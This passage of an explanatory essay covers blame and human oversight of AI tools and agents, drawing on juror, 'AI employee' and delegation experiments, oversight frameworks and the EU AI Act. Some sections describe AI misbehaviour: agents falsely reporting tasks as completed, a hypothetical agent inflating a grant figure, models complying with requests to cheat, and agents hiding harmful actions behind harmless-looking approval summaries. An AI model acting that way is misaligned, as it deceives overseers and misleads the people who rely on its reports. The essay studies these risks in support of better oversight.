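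| Proportionate liability | Makes each defendant pay only for their own share | A owes $1,000, even if B cannot pay |
| Joint and several liability | Lets the victim collect the full compensation from any defendant at fault | A may have to pay $99,000 |
| Modified joint and several liability | Does this only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | B may have to pay $99,000, but A owes only $1,000 |

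In the case of the leaked novel, suppose that the editor has no money and the state uses comparative negligence with proportionate liability. The author would receive $55,000 from the deployer under Juror A's division, $47,000 under Juror B's and $30,000 under Juror C's. Under joint and several liability, the deployer could instead have to pay $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000. Blame shifted to the editor would then no longer reduce what the author receives, but blame shifted to the author still would.

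Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They acknowledge that this would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 judgments by their broader measure. It could also make a deployer slightly at fault pay the share of a user who was mostly at fault.

Such a rule might lead jurors to find a wealthy company at fault just so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned a pair of rules and saw how much money each division of fault would produce. For about two-thirds of them, one rule had a threshold at which the payment changed sharply. Only 10 of their 258 judgments (3.9 percent) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) among jurors who had not learned about it. One juror lowered the victim's fault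 from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to allow compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect by itself. Together, they moved judgments an estimated 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. But many jurors had started too far from the threshold for a small adjustment to change the result, so the experiment gave them limited opportunity to manipulate it.

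The participants also differed from a typical jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Each participant judged the cases alone from a short description, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it together.

### Why the results seem to conflict

In both the hacking study and the loan experiments, people blamed an AI less than a human in the same role. When an AI chose to hack a bank, people gave it 74 points of blame and the user, Brown, 50, but they gave 94 to a human who made the same choice. In the loan experiments, people held a bank employee more responsible when her partner was an AI than when her partner was human. The AI partner received slightly over half of the responsibility in the first experiment, at about 52 points, while a human partner received 59. In the later experiments, the AI received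 less than half, and again less than a human partner.

Blame may also depend on whether people know who caused the harm. Readers of the hacking story are told that the AI chose the crime, whereas readers of the loan stories never learn who made the mistake. People may blame whoever chose the harmful step if they know who that was, and otherwise assume that the human had more freedom to prevent the harm. None of these experiments compared people who were told who chose the step with people who had to guess, so this explanation needs a direct test.

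If it is right, the charity's employee has good reason to keep the session record. A record showing that the agent chose the enrolment column by itself could lead the funder to blame her less. Without that record, the funder might know only that she and an AI system prepared the report, and might hold her more responsible than if she had worked with a colleague.

The results also depend on whom people can blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants could give the AI a high rating without lowering Brown's. In the loan experiments, participants had to give the employee every point they did not give the AI. Nguyen and colleagues offered jurors four parties to blame and taught them a legal test of fault, and most of the jurors assigned no fault to the AI.

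The way organisations design forms for reporting mistakes also limits whom people can blame. If the charity's form has space only for the name of the employee responsible, people cannot use it to name the agent, its developer or the manager who let the agent file reports unattended.

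## Do people act less carefully when the AI is a colleague or an agent?

The experiments on blame mostly asked outsiders to judge a harm after it had happened, but people who work with an AI system have to decide beforehand how carefully to check it. They may look less hard for mistakes if they expect the system to share the blame. Calling the system a colleague could have this effect even if nothing else about it changed. Giving it a goal instead of instructions changes the work itself, and could affect how people behave whatever they call the system.

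### Companies with AI on the staff

In the summer of 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers. It backed away from part of the plan after criticism, according to *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). Other companies have continued with the idea. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources or finance. Of these, 31 percent said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

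Fortune (2026) reports a higher figure from a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), in which 76 percent of executives said they saw agentic AI more as a coworker. That figure measures how executives think about AI, whereas the 23 percent describes something their organisations have done. The managers in the survey by Wiles and colleagues came from a professional expert network, so its two percentages may not hold for companies in general.

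The labels also overlap. Among managers whose organisations had AI agents on a chart, 51 percent said the organisation presents AI as a teammate, and 76 percent said it presents AI as a tool.

Wiles and colleagues define an AI employee as an AI agent to which an organisation has given an established role, such as a set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. Their example is an imaginary system called Heath Ledger, which works in a finance department and has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and schedules routine payments, but a manager must sign off before any money leaves the company. The underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that one person operates. However, a real company that starts calling an agent an employee may also give it new permissions, and it would then be hard to tell whether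 the label or the permissions changed people's behaviour.

### The accountability wedge

A manager who drafts a budget with an AI tool will probably regard the budget as her own work, as she would if she had used a spreadsheet. Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that someone who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might eventually become convinced that "Steve made a mistake". Some companies already talk this way. One manager told the researchers about an agent named Kevin, and said that when an error occurs, people ask why Kevin made it, according to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

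Wiles and colleagues argue that the word "employee" makes approving a document feel like supervising someone else's work. Managers then tend to attribute mistakes to whoever produced the document. This makes some sense with a human employee, because the manager can train, reward, discipline or reassign that person. An AI system does not respond to any of these in the ordinary way. The researchers call the result an **accountability wedge**, a mismatch between who seems responsible for an outcome and who can be made to answer for it. Another manager they interviewed said the company would not penalize an AI for a mistake, but that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

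The wedge differs from a responsibility gap because someone may well deserve the blame. The manager approved the budget and could have checked it, but she doesn't feel that the mistake is hers.

The researchers also draw on economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control based on information and initiative. The manager keeps her formal authority as long as she signs off on the work. But if she relies on the draft without checking it, much of the real authority passes to the system that wrote it.

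### Identical documents from three sources

To test whether the label affects checking, Wiles and colleagues invited the surveyed managers to a second session about a week later. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budget documents. Within each field the documents were identical, but the researchers randomly varied the story about where they came from. The finance managers read one of these:

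- **AI tool.** The manager had recently started using an AI tool and had used it to draft the documents.
- **AI employee.** An AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team as a direct report six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisational chart.
- **Human employee.** A recent hire called Alex had drafted them. Alex had also been a direct report for six months and appeared on the chart.

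Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part in this session and 813 passed an attention check.

The main measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors a manager caught (recall) with the share of her flags that marked real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are ten errors, and a manager flags five passages, four of which contain errors. Her recall is 0.4, her precision is 0.8 and her F1 score is 0.53. Missing errors and flagging passages that were fine both lower the F1 score.

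The managers could also request another reviewer. Almost all of them did so when there was no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review would gain three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lose three if she had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 percent of the accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leadership.

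### The effect appeared only in some organisations

In the full sample, describing the AI as an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was 0.48 in the tool group and within 0.01 of that in the other two groups.

The results differed for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table shows estimates for these managers only, calculated by adding each description's estimated effect to the tool group's average.

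| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Requested a review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | – |

Describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool lowered error detection by 7 percentage points (16 percent) and raised requests for review by 22 points (44 percent). It also lowered the manager's share of accountability by about 9 points and raised the AI system's share by about 8. There was little evidence of these effects among managers at other organisations.

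Wiles and colleagues suggest that calling an AI system an employee affects people's behaviour only if they have reason to take the label seriously. A manager whose organisation has never given an AI system a formal role may treat "AI employee" as a figure of speech. By this reasoning, the charity could call its AI system a colleague in a newsletter with little effect on how its staff check grant reports, but adding the system to the staff chart might make them less careful.

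The results for Alex, the human employee, suggest that managers do not always become careless when a subordinate does the work. At organisations with AI agents on their charts, managers seemed to check Alex's documents at least as well as an AI tool's, and they kept more accountability for themselves. The estimates for Alex are uncertain, but they point in the opposite direction from those for ALEX-3.

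### Were the managers passing the buck?

If the managers had simply trusted ALEX-3 more, they would probably have asked for fewer reviews. Wiles thinks they felt that the problem belonged to someone else. As she put it to Dunham, "It's already not my job". According to a post by Heil (2026), also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a later version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect. It suggests that asking for a review can protect a manager by recording that she did not sign off alone.

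But many of the requests for help may have been sensible, because anyone who caught fewer than half of the errors gained tickets by asking. At organisations with AI agents on their org charts, the tool group caught about 37 percent of the errors on average, and the AI employee group about 30 percent.

The March 2026 draft of the paper also measured whether managers requested another review when they had done badly and declined one when they had done well. Compared with its effect at other organisations, the AI employee description raised the share of these well-matched decisions by 20 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show whether managers requested another review to avoid responsibility or because they realised their own was poor. It also didn't follow the documents any further, so a second reviewer might have caught the errors that the first had missed.

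### How strong is the evidence?

The main findings come from a fairly small group. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at organisations with AI agents on a chart, the group had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description.

The researchers compared the label's effect at these organisations with its effect elsewhere to show that it matters more there. The evidence for a difference was strongest for requests for review (p < 0.01) and weaker for error detection (p < 0.05). For the manager's own accountability, it met only the looser threshold of p < 0.1. The accountability wedge therefore has the weakest evidence, even though it is the proposed explanation for the other results. The managers also assigned accountability after they had finished checking, so the order of events doesn't show that feeling less accountable made them less careful.

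Wiles and colleagues did not randomly assign managers to organisations. The organisations with AI agents on their charts were larger on average, and a larger share of their respondents were ordinary managers rather than directors or executives. The researchers checked whether company size, working in the technology industry or using AI every day would produce the same pattern. None did, but something they did not check could still explain it.

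It also matters whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance, because anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes but does not mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that this was not the primary comparison the researchers preregistered. The result is therefore a good reason to run another experiment with more managers from such organisations.

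The March draft, which is marked preliminary, dates the fieldwork to January 2025. That appears to be a misprint, since the researchers registered the study on 6 January 2026 and planned to run the experiment from 9 to 16 January. According to Dunham, the version of 1 July 2026, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still reports a fall in error detection of about 16 percent. Heil, writing in November about a version with another subtitle, gives 17 percent. Both say the effect appears only among managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

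Many summaries leave out this restriction. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* states that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee", as if this applied to all managers. O’Donnell (2026) gives the same figure, also without the restriction, in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, an article for MIT Technology Review. Rogelberg's article leaves it out too, and reports that people in the AI employee group worried more about AI replacing them. The March draft found no such effect in the experiment, though in the survey, managers' worry about their jobs was correlated with their leaders presenting AI as a teammate.

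Three of the paper's four authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. BCG therefore has a commercial interest in the message that companies need to plan carefully how they introduce AI agents, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Is the label worth using?

Some companies call AI an employee because they hope staff will accept it more readily. The experiment found no sign that this works, although around 90 percent of the managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI, so the label had little room to raise that share.

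*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. Its practical recommendations are similar to BCG's, although the two sound opposed. Wiles and colleagues want every agent to have a human owner who is accountable for its work, and they want minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. A company could write a job description for an agent and name the person accountable for it without presenting the agent as a member of staff.

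### Giving a machine rules or a goal

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers saw the documents only after they were finished. People can also behave badly earlier, when they tell a machine what to do. Köbis and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature.

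The main task was a standard test of honesty in which people see the result of a die roll and report it. Higher reports earn more money, so people have a reason to lie. Some participants reported the result themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, either by writing explicit rules or by giving it only a goal.

Participants who wrote rules had to specify what the machine should report for each possible die roll. To cheat, they would have to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". Participants who set a goal chose a point on a scale from maximizing accuracy to maximizing profit, and the machine worked out what to report.

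| Who reported the result | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A machine given only a goal | About 12–16% |

People were less honest when they used a machine, and much less honest when they did not have to specify what it should do. The pattern was similar whether participants had to delegate or could choose to, so dishonest people's preference for the machine does not fully explain it.

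A vague instruction makes cheating easier because the person never has to state the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" will almost certainly notice that it is dishonest, but someone who moves a control towards profit can tell herself that she only expressed a preference and the machine chose how to satisfy it. People can make the same excuse about many ordinary business instructions. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* warns that when people delegate a goal that seems acceptable, the system can determine the methods used to reach it.

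For example, the charity's employee might tell an agent to "make our results look as strong as possible", and the agent might then falsely report that 412 children had finished the course. She would not have asked for a false number, and might not have wanted one. But she would have given the agent a reason to use the larger figure, and she could have predicted that this might affect what it wrote.

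The percentages warrant some caution because writing a false rule and moving a control partway towards profit are different acts, and some people may not have thought of the second as cheating. The sums were also small, and nobody relied on the die rolls the way a funder relies on a grant report. The gap is so large that these differences probably affect its exact size more than its direction.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for another person or a language model. When the instructions were to cheat fully, the models were far more likely to comply than the people who received them. Explicit prohibitions about the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often. A manager may hesitate to ask a human assistant for a false figure because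 the assistant could object or tell someone else. If a machine complies, the manager loses that check on her own behaviour.

### The name and the delegation

Wiles and colleagues changed only what managers read about the source of the documents. ALEX-3 had no more access or authority than the AI tool, and the managers had the same power to correct the errors in both cases. Any change in their behaviour must therefore have been caused by the description.

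But the descriptions differed in more than the system's name. The manager had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it herself, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had drafted them for her. A manager might check ALEX-3's work less carefully because she assumes someone would have noticed any serious problems by now, or because she delegated the work, whatever the system is called. About three-quarters of the tool group correctly remembered afterwards who had drafted the documents, compared with about nine in ten of the AI employee group, so the descriptions also differed in how memorable they were.

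Köbis and colleagues varied the kind of instructions participants gave a machine, and honesty fell without participants having to think of it as a colleague. However, the study measured what people asked the machine to do, not how carefully they checked its work.

Neither experiment shows whether people check an agent's work less carefully because it actually did more of the work by itself. To find out, researchers could have some managers direct a system step by step and others give it only a goal. They would tell half of each group that the system is a tool and the other half that it is an employee, then have everyone review the same document containing errors. If only the label made a difference, a company could solve the problem by changing what it calls its agents. If managers who gave only a goal caught fewer errors even when told the system was a tool, changing the label would not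 be enough.

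## What oversight suits each role, and does it work?

Catching an AI system's mistakes takes human oversight, which means arrangements that let people understand, correct or stop what the system does. Changing what a company calls the system does not provide this. Arrangements that suit a tool may be useless for an agent, because an agent can act before anyone has read its work.

### Matching oversight to the role

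| Role | Suitable oversight | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Checking the output before using it | The person skips the check |
| Partner | A shared plan, and the power to take over any part of the work | The person trusts a draft she helped to shape |
| AI agent | Limited permissions, approval of consequential actions, monitoring, logs and a stop control | Requests for approval come too often or leave out the important facts |

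In the partner version of the grant report, a shared plan would have helped if it had stated which column each figure came from. The employee would still have needed to check the source for any number she had not supplied herself.

For agents, *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes three arrangements that might suit small and medium-sized companies. A "read-first" agent can search records and write drafts but can't change anything in the company's systems. A "prepare-and-approve" agent fills in a form or drafts an email and waits for a person to confirm it. A "standard-case" agent handles narrowly defined routine cases by itself and passes anything unusual to a person.

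A read-first agent would have drafted the charity's report and left the employee to file it. A prepare-and-approve agent would have completed the funder's form and waited for her approval. Only a standard-case agent could have sent the 412 without anyone seeing it, and only if the charity's definition of a routine case did not exclude the mix-up. The proposal is sensible, but Koch and Wellbrock have no new data on how well it works.

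Logs are useful only if they show who did what. In the agent version, the employee gave the system access to her own account, so the funder's website would record that she filed the report. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs and credentials that people can revoke. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 percent of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity. At such an organisation, the logs could attribute an agent's actions to an employee and so put her in a moral crumple zone.

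A stop control also has limits, since it can't retract a report the agent has already filed. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes more gradual controls, such as slowing down an agent's use of other software or cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and proposals to group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. None of these measures can undo the filing if the funder doesn't allow withdrawals, so the charity's best time to intervene is before the agent files.

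### Which actions need approval?

Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus's companion report, on human oversight, assumes that people cannot approve every step when agents take long, complex series of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points instead, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can also monitor the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help them.

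Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly asks organisations, in its 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, to decide which actions need a person's approval. The framework lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. If the charity can't withdraw a report, filing one is irreversible and would need approval even if the agent had never made a mistake. The employee would then be an approver rather than an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale.

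Some companies have built such checkpoints into their products. According to OpenAI's documentation, Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. LangChain's software for building agents lets a person approve, edit or reject an action. The charity's employee could use the edit option to change 412 to 287 and let the filing go ahead, provided the approval request showed her the figure.

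The Consensus also recommends relaxing these requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This is reasonable, but it takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the charity's agent has filed twenty accurate reports. If errors occur independently, an agent that gets one report in ten wrong still has a 12 percent chance of getting twenty in a row right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, the charity would need about 300 correct reports in a row.

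Somebody would also have to check those reports to know whether they are accurate. If the developer replaces the model, the old results may not apply to the new one. A charity that files a dozen reports a year will probably never collect enough evidence to justify skipping approval, and would gain little from skipping it. A company whose agent sorts thousands of emails a day can test the agent much faster, and can keep checking a random sample after it stops approving each one.

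### What makes an overseer effective?

An approval step accomplishes little if the person in charge of it can't do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or the effects it has;
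- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide what to do and follow through, which someone who is exhausted or numb with boredom may be unable to do; and
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

An overseer has causal power if she can press a button that halts an entire production line, even if she would hate to press it, but not if the button isn't connected to anything. When a box lets the charity's employee choose whether to submit the report but shows her no figures, she has causal power without epistemic access. If her director has told her to make the results look good, her intentions may not fit the role either. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of a human resources manager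 who has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair treatment by the system that ranks them.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not settle how much of each is enough. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a system that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to ignore the recommendation and report the problem.

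According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A company that appoints an overseer but withholds the information she needs therefore has no effective oversight, and can't fairly hold her responsible for what she misses.

It is unclear, though, whether the "sufficient knowledge" that Sterz and colleagues require includes knowledge an overseer lacks but could easily have obtained. If it doesn't, the employee in the partner version could avoid responsibility by not opening the spreadsheet.

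Some evidence suggests that overseers' sense of their role depends on similar conditions. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. The results describe how participants felt, not how well they oversaw the drone, but they suggest that an overseer whose only real option is to agree may notice that her role is a formality.

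Employers can influence most of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers on examples of the system's errors and giving them enough time to respond to warnings. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers may be more likely to want to do their job well if it is motivating and satisfying. Making overseers accountable can help or hurt. Someone who must justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to write a report each time she overrides the system, she may stop overriding it. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed felt a similar pressure to go along with his system's recommendations.

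### Why people stop checking

People often rely on a system's output instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when a system usually works well, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may slip into what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness", so keeping a person alert for an agent's rare mistakes becomes harder as the agent's record improves.

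Seeing the system's answer first can also distort a person's judgement. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to have people reach their own conclusion before they see the output. For example, the charity's employee could look up how many children finished the course before opening the draft. That is easy for one figure, but checking every figure in a long report this way could take as long as writing it herself.

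Agents add the problem of approval fatigue, in which people who get one confirmation request after another start approving them without reading. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, have each told the US government that this is a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down with requests or by having an agent present a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action, which would then be logged as approved by a human.

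In Anthropic's 2026 data on Claude Code, experienced users relied less on approvals than new users but interrupted the agent more. The agent also stopped to ask questions more often as tasks became more complex. People therefore seem to replace some approvals with other forms of oversight. The data do not show how many harmful actions got past either group, so they do not establish whether the experienced users' approach is safer.

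Even a measure of results can mislead. Suppose a software firm uses AI to double the number of code changes its developers make, and the share it later reverses stays the same. That would be encouraging, since one might expect quality to fall when people have twice as much code to review. But a firm reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the share would leave out undiscovered faults. The number of reversals would also double.

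### Reviewing everything or reviewing less

Checking every action might seem the safest policy, but it can let more harm through than checking some of them carefully. An invented example shows how. Suppose an agent at a large charity takes 400 actions a day, such as sending emails and updating records, and 1 percent of them would do harm. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

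Missed harms = N × p × (1 − s × d)

where N is the number of actions, p is the share that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches.

| | Review everything | Review selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a day (N × p) | 4 | 4 |
| Share that reach the reviewer (s) | 100% | 75% |
| Share of those that she catches (d) | 50% | 90% |
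| Missed harms a day | 2 | 1.3 |

The reviewer might catch more under the selective policy because she has more time for each action. If she has 400 minutes a day and the charity sends her 40 actions instead of 400, she can spend ten minutes on each instead of one. Three of the 40 are harmful, compared with four of the 400, so she also finds problems often enough to keep expecting them.

The selective policy is better only if the reviewer catches more than half of the harmful actions (s × d > 0.5). If she catches 90 percent of the harmful actions she sees, at least 56 percent of them have to reach her. If only half reach her, she misses 2.2 a day, which is more than she would miss by reviewing everything.

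Of the 1.3 missed harms, one never reaches the reviewer. Training her better could prevent at most the other 0.3, so the charity would gain more from improving how it selects actions for review. A fixed rule that every filing goes to a person doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistakes. If the agent decided what to send her, one that confuses enrolments with completions would not flag a report containing the same error.

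More reliable agents do not necessarily cause less harm, because people give them more to do. Suppose a new model halves the harmful share to 0.5 percent, and the charity responds by giving it 2,000 actions a day. That makes ten harmful actions a day, of which 3.25 get through under the same selective policy. The charity would also have to find someone to review the extra actions, or the detection rate would probably fall.

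The formula counts every harm equally, although leaking one child's medical record may be worse than misfiling fifty emails. It also treats each action as harmful or harmless by itself, but some of the harm agents do arises only from many actions together.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages email and meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so over a week most of the meetings it declines are with students. The head of the group would object to this pattern, but she could have approved every refusal without noticing it.

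Baum and colleagues call the review of an agent's actions, individually or in aggregate, "reactive" oversight. They argue that agents also need "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets conditions before the agent starts and revises them in light of what it does. Their name for these conditions is a "normative agenda", which typically has four kinds of content. For the research group, it might include:

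- a purpose, such as keeping the head's week manageable;
- limits on what the agent may do, such as never forwarding unpublished manuscripts;
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to mentor students; and
- triggers for involving a person, such as declining the same student twice.

She doesn't have to think of everything in advance, because she can look through the agent's records for patterns every so often and change the agenda. She may learn from the week of declined students that she had a priority she never wrote down. The triggers also determine when the agent brings her back in, so anticipatory oversight supplements approvals and monitoring.

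This works only if the system meets three requirements. It must be able to represent reasons and exceptions as well as a fixed list of rules. It must let her compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda, which she can't do if it produces more explanations than anyone has time to read. Her revisions must also take effect reliably and soon enough to matter.

The proposal builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which left open whose reasons a system should respond to. Baum and colleagues answer that it should respond to the reasons that come with the role of the person who delegates the work. The head of a research group, for example, has a duty to supervise students whether or not she feels like it. This is a good answer when one person is in charge, but it is less helpful for the grant report, where the employee, her director and the charity all have a say. Baum and colleagues say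 their account would need further work to cover several decision-makers or an institution.

### Answering for what the agent did

Baum and colleagues also argue that the person in charge fulfils her duty to guard against harm by setting and maintaining the agenda. If harm occurs anyway, she owes the people affected an answer. This applies Kiener's strict answerability, which does not depend on fault, to agents.

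Suppose a student asks why he couldn't get a meeting for a month. The head of the group might justify the refusals by showing that urgent deadlines had to come first. Or she might admit that the agenda was wrong but offer an excuse, if she could not reasonably have known about the gap. If she has neither, she may deserve blame. The student is entitled to an answer even if she can't reconstruct why the agent refused him.

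The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view. He argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that no one has this opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons, and that she could take precautions each time she revised the agenda. This reply is convincing if she could foresee the general type of harm, such as a leak of confidential work, but not the particular leak. It is less convincing if nobody could have foreseen even the type.

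Who else must answer depends on what failed. If the head of the group wrote a careless agenda or never read the records, she is at fault. If she did both properly but the system didn't follow the agenda, its developer must answer. The head and the developer can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Whether either has to pay compensation is a separate question.

Anticipatory oversight takes regular time and attention, which an employer may not provide. An organisation could also keep an agenda and a schedule of inspections without changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues accept that their account makes this "illusion of control" easier to identify but does not prevent it.

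Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet the three requirements. They cite the *Agents of Chaos* study, in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. A person who used those reports to revise the agenda would be relying on false information. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent until effective oversight of it is possible.

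### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU has made human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty and divided it between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

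- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

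These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. The power to override or stop a system is causal power, and understanding the system's limits is part of epistemic access. The duties deal less well with automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with one minute per decision may be aware of automation bias and still not have time to check anything.

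The duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use rather than its autonomy. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. If the charity used a model to rank applicants, the duties could apply even if a manager made every final decision. An agent that files the charity's grant reports unattended would probably be exempt, because grant reporting is not a listed use.

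Autonomy still affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". The European Commission also says, in preliminary guidance, that autonomy and use of other software can be decisive in whether the general-purpose model behind an agent counts as posing "systemic risk". Providers of models in that category have further duties.

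None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for compliance were not ready.

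### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents and objected to the whole approach. As Sterz and colleagues describe the criticism, people often cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the requirement may only make a flawed system look acceptable. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Asking them to supervise is also ironic, since organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to make better decisions than people do.

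The review formula shows how this could do harm. Suppose a council would accept an unsupervised system only if at most 1 percent of its decisions were harmful, but accepts a system with a 2 percent rate when told that a person will check every decision. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful decisions, 1 percent of all decisions are still harmful. The council has paid for a reviewer without making the public any safer, and people may now blame her for the harm. If she catches fewer than half, the public is worse off than with the safer system and no reviewer.

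Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, human operators found errors made by automated systems, and researchers have learned more about what helps them do this. In one promising method, the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

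This reply is compatible with Green's main demand. If oversight works only in some conditions, an organisation needs to find out whether its own works. It could plant known errors among the outputs and count how many its reviewers catch, as Wiles and colleagues did with their "AI employee". The charity could put a few false figures into draft reports before deciding whether the employee's approval is a real safeguard, but it would have to make sure that none of them reached the funder.

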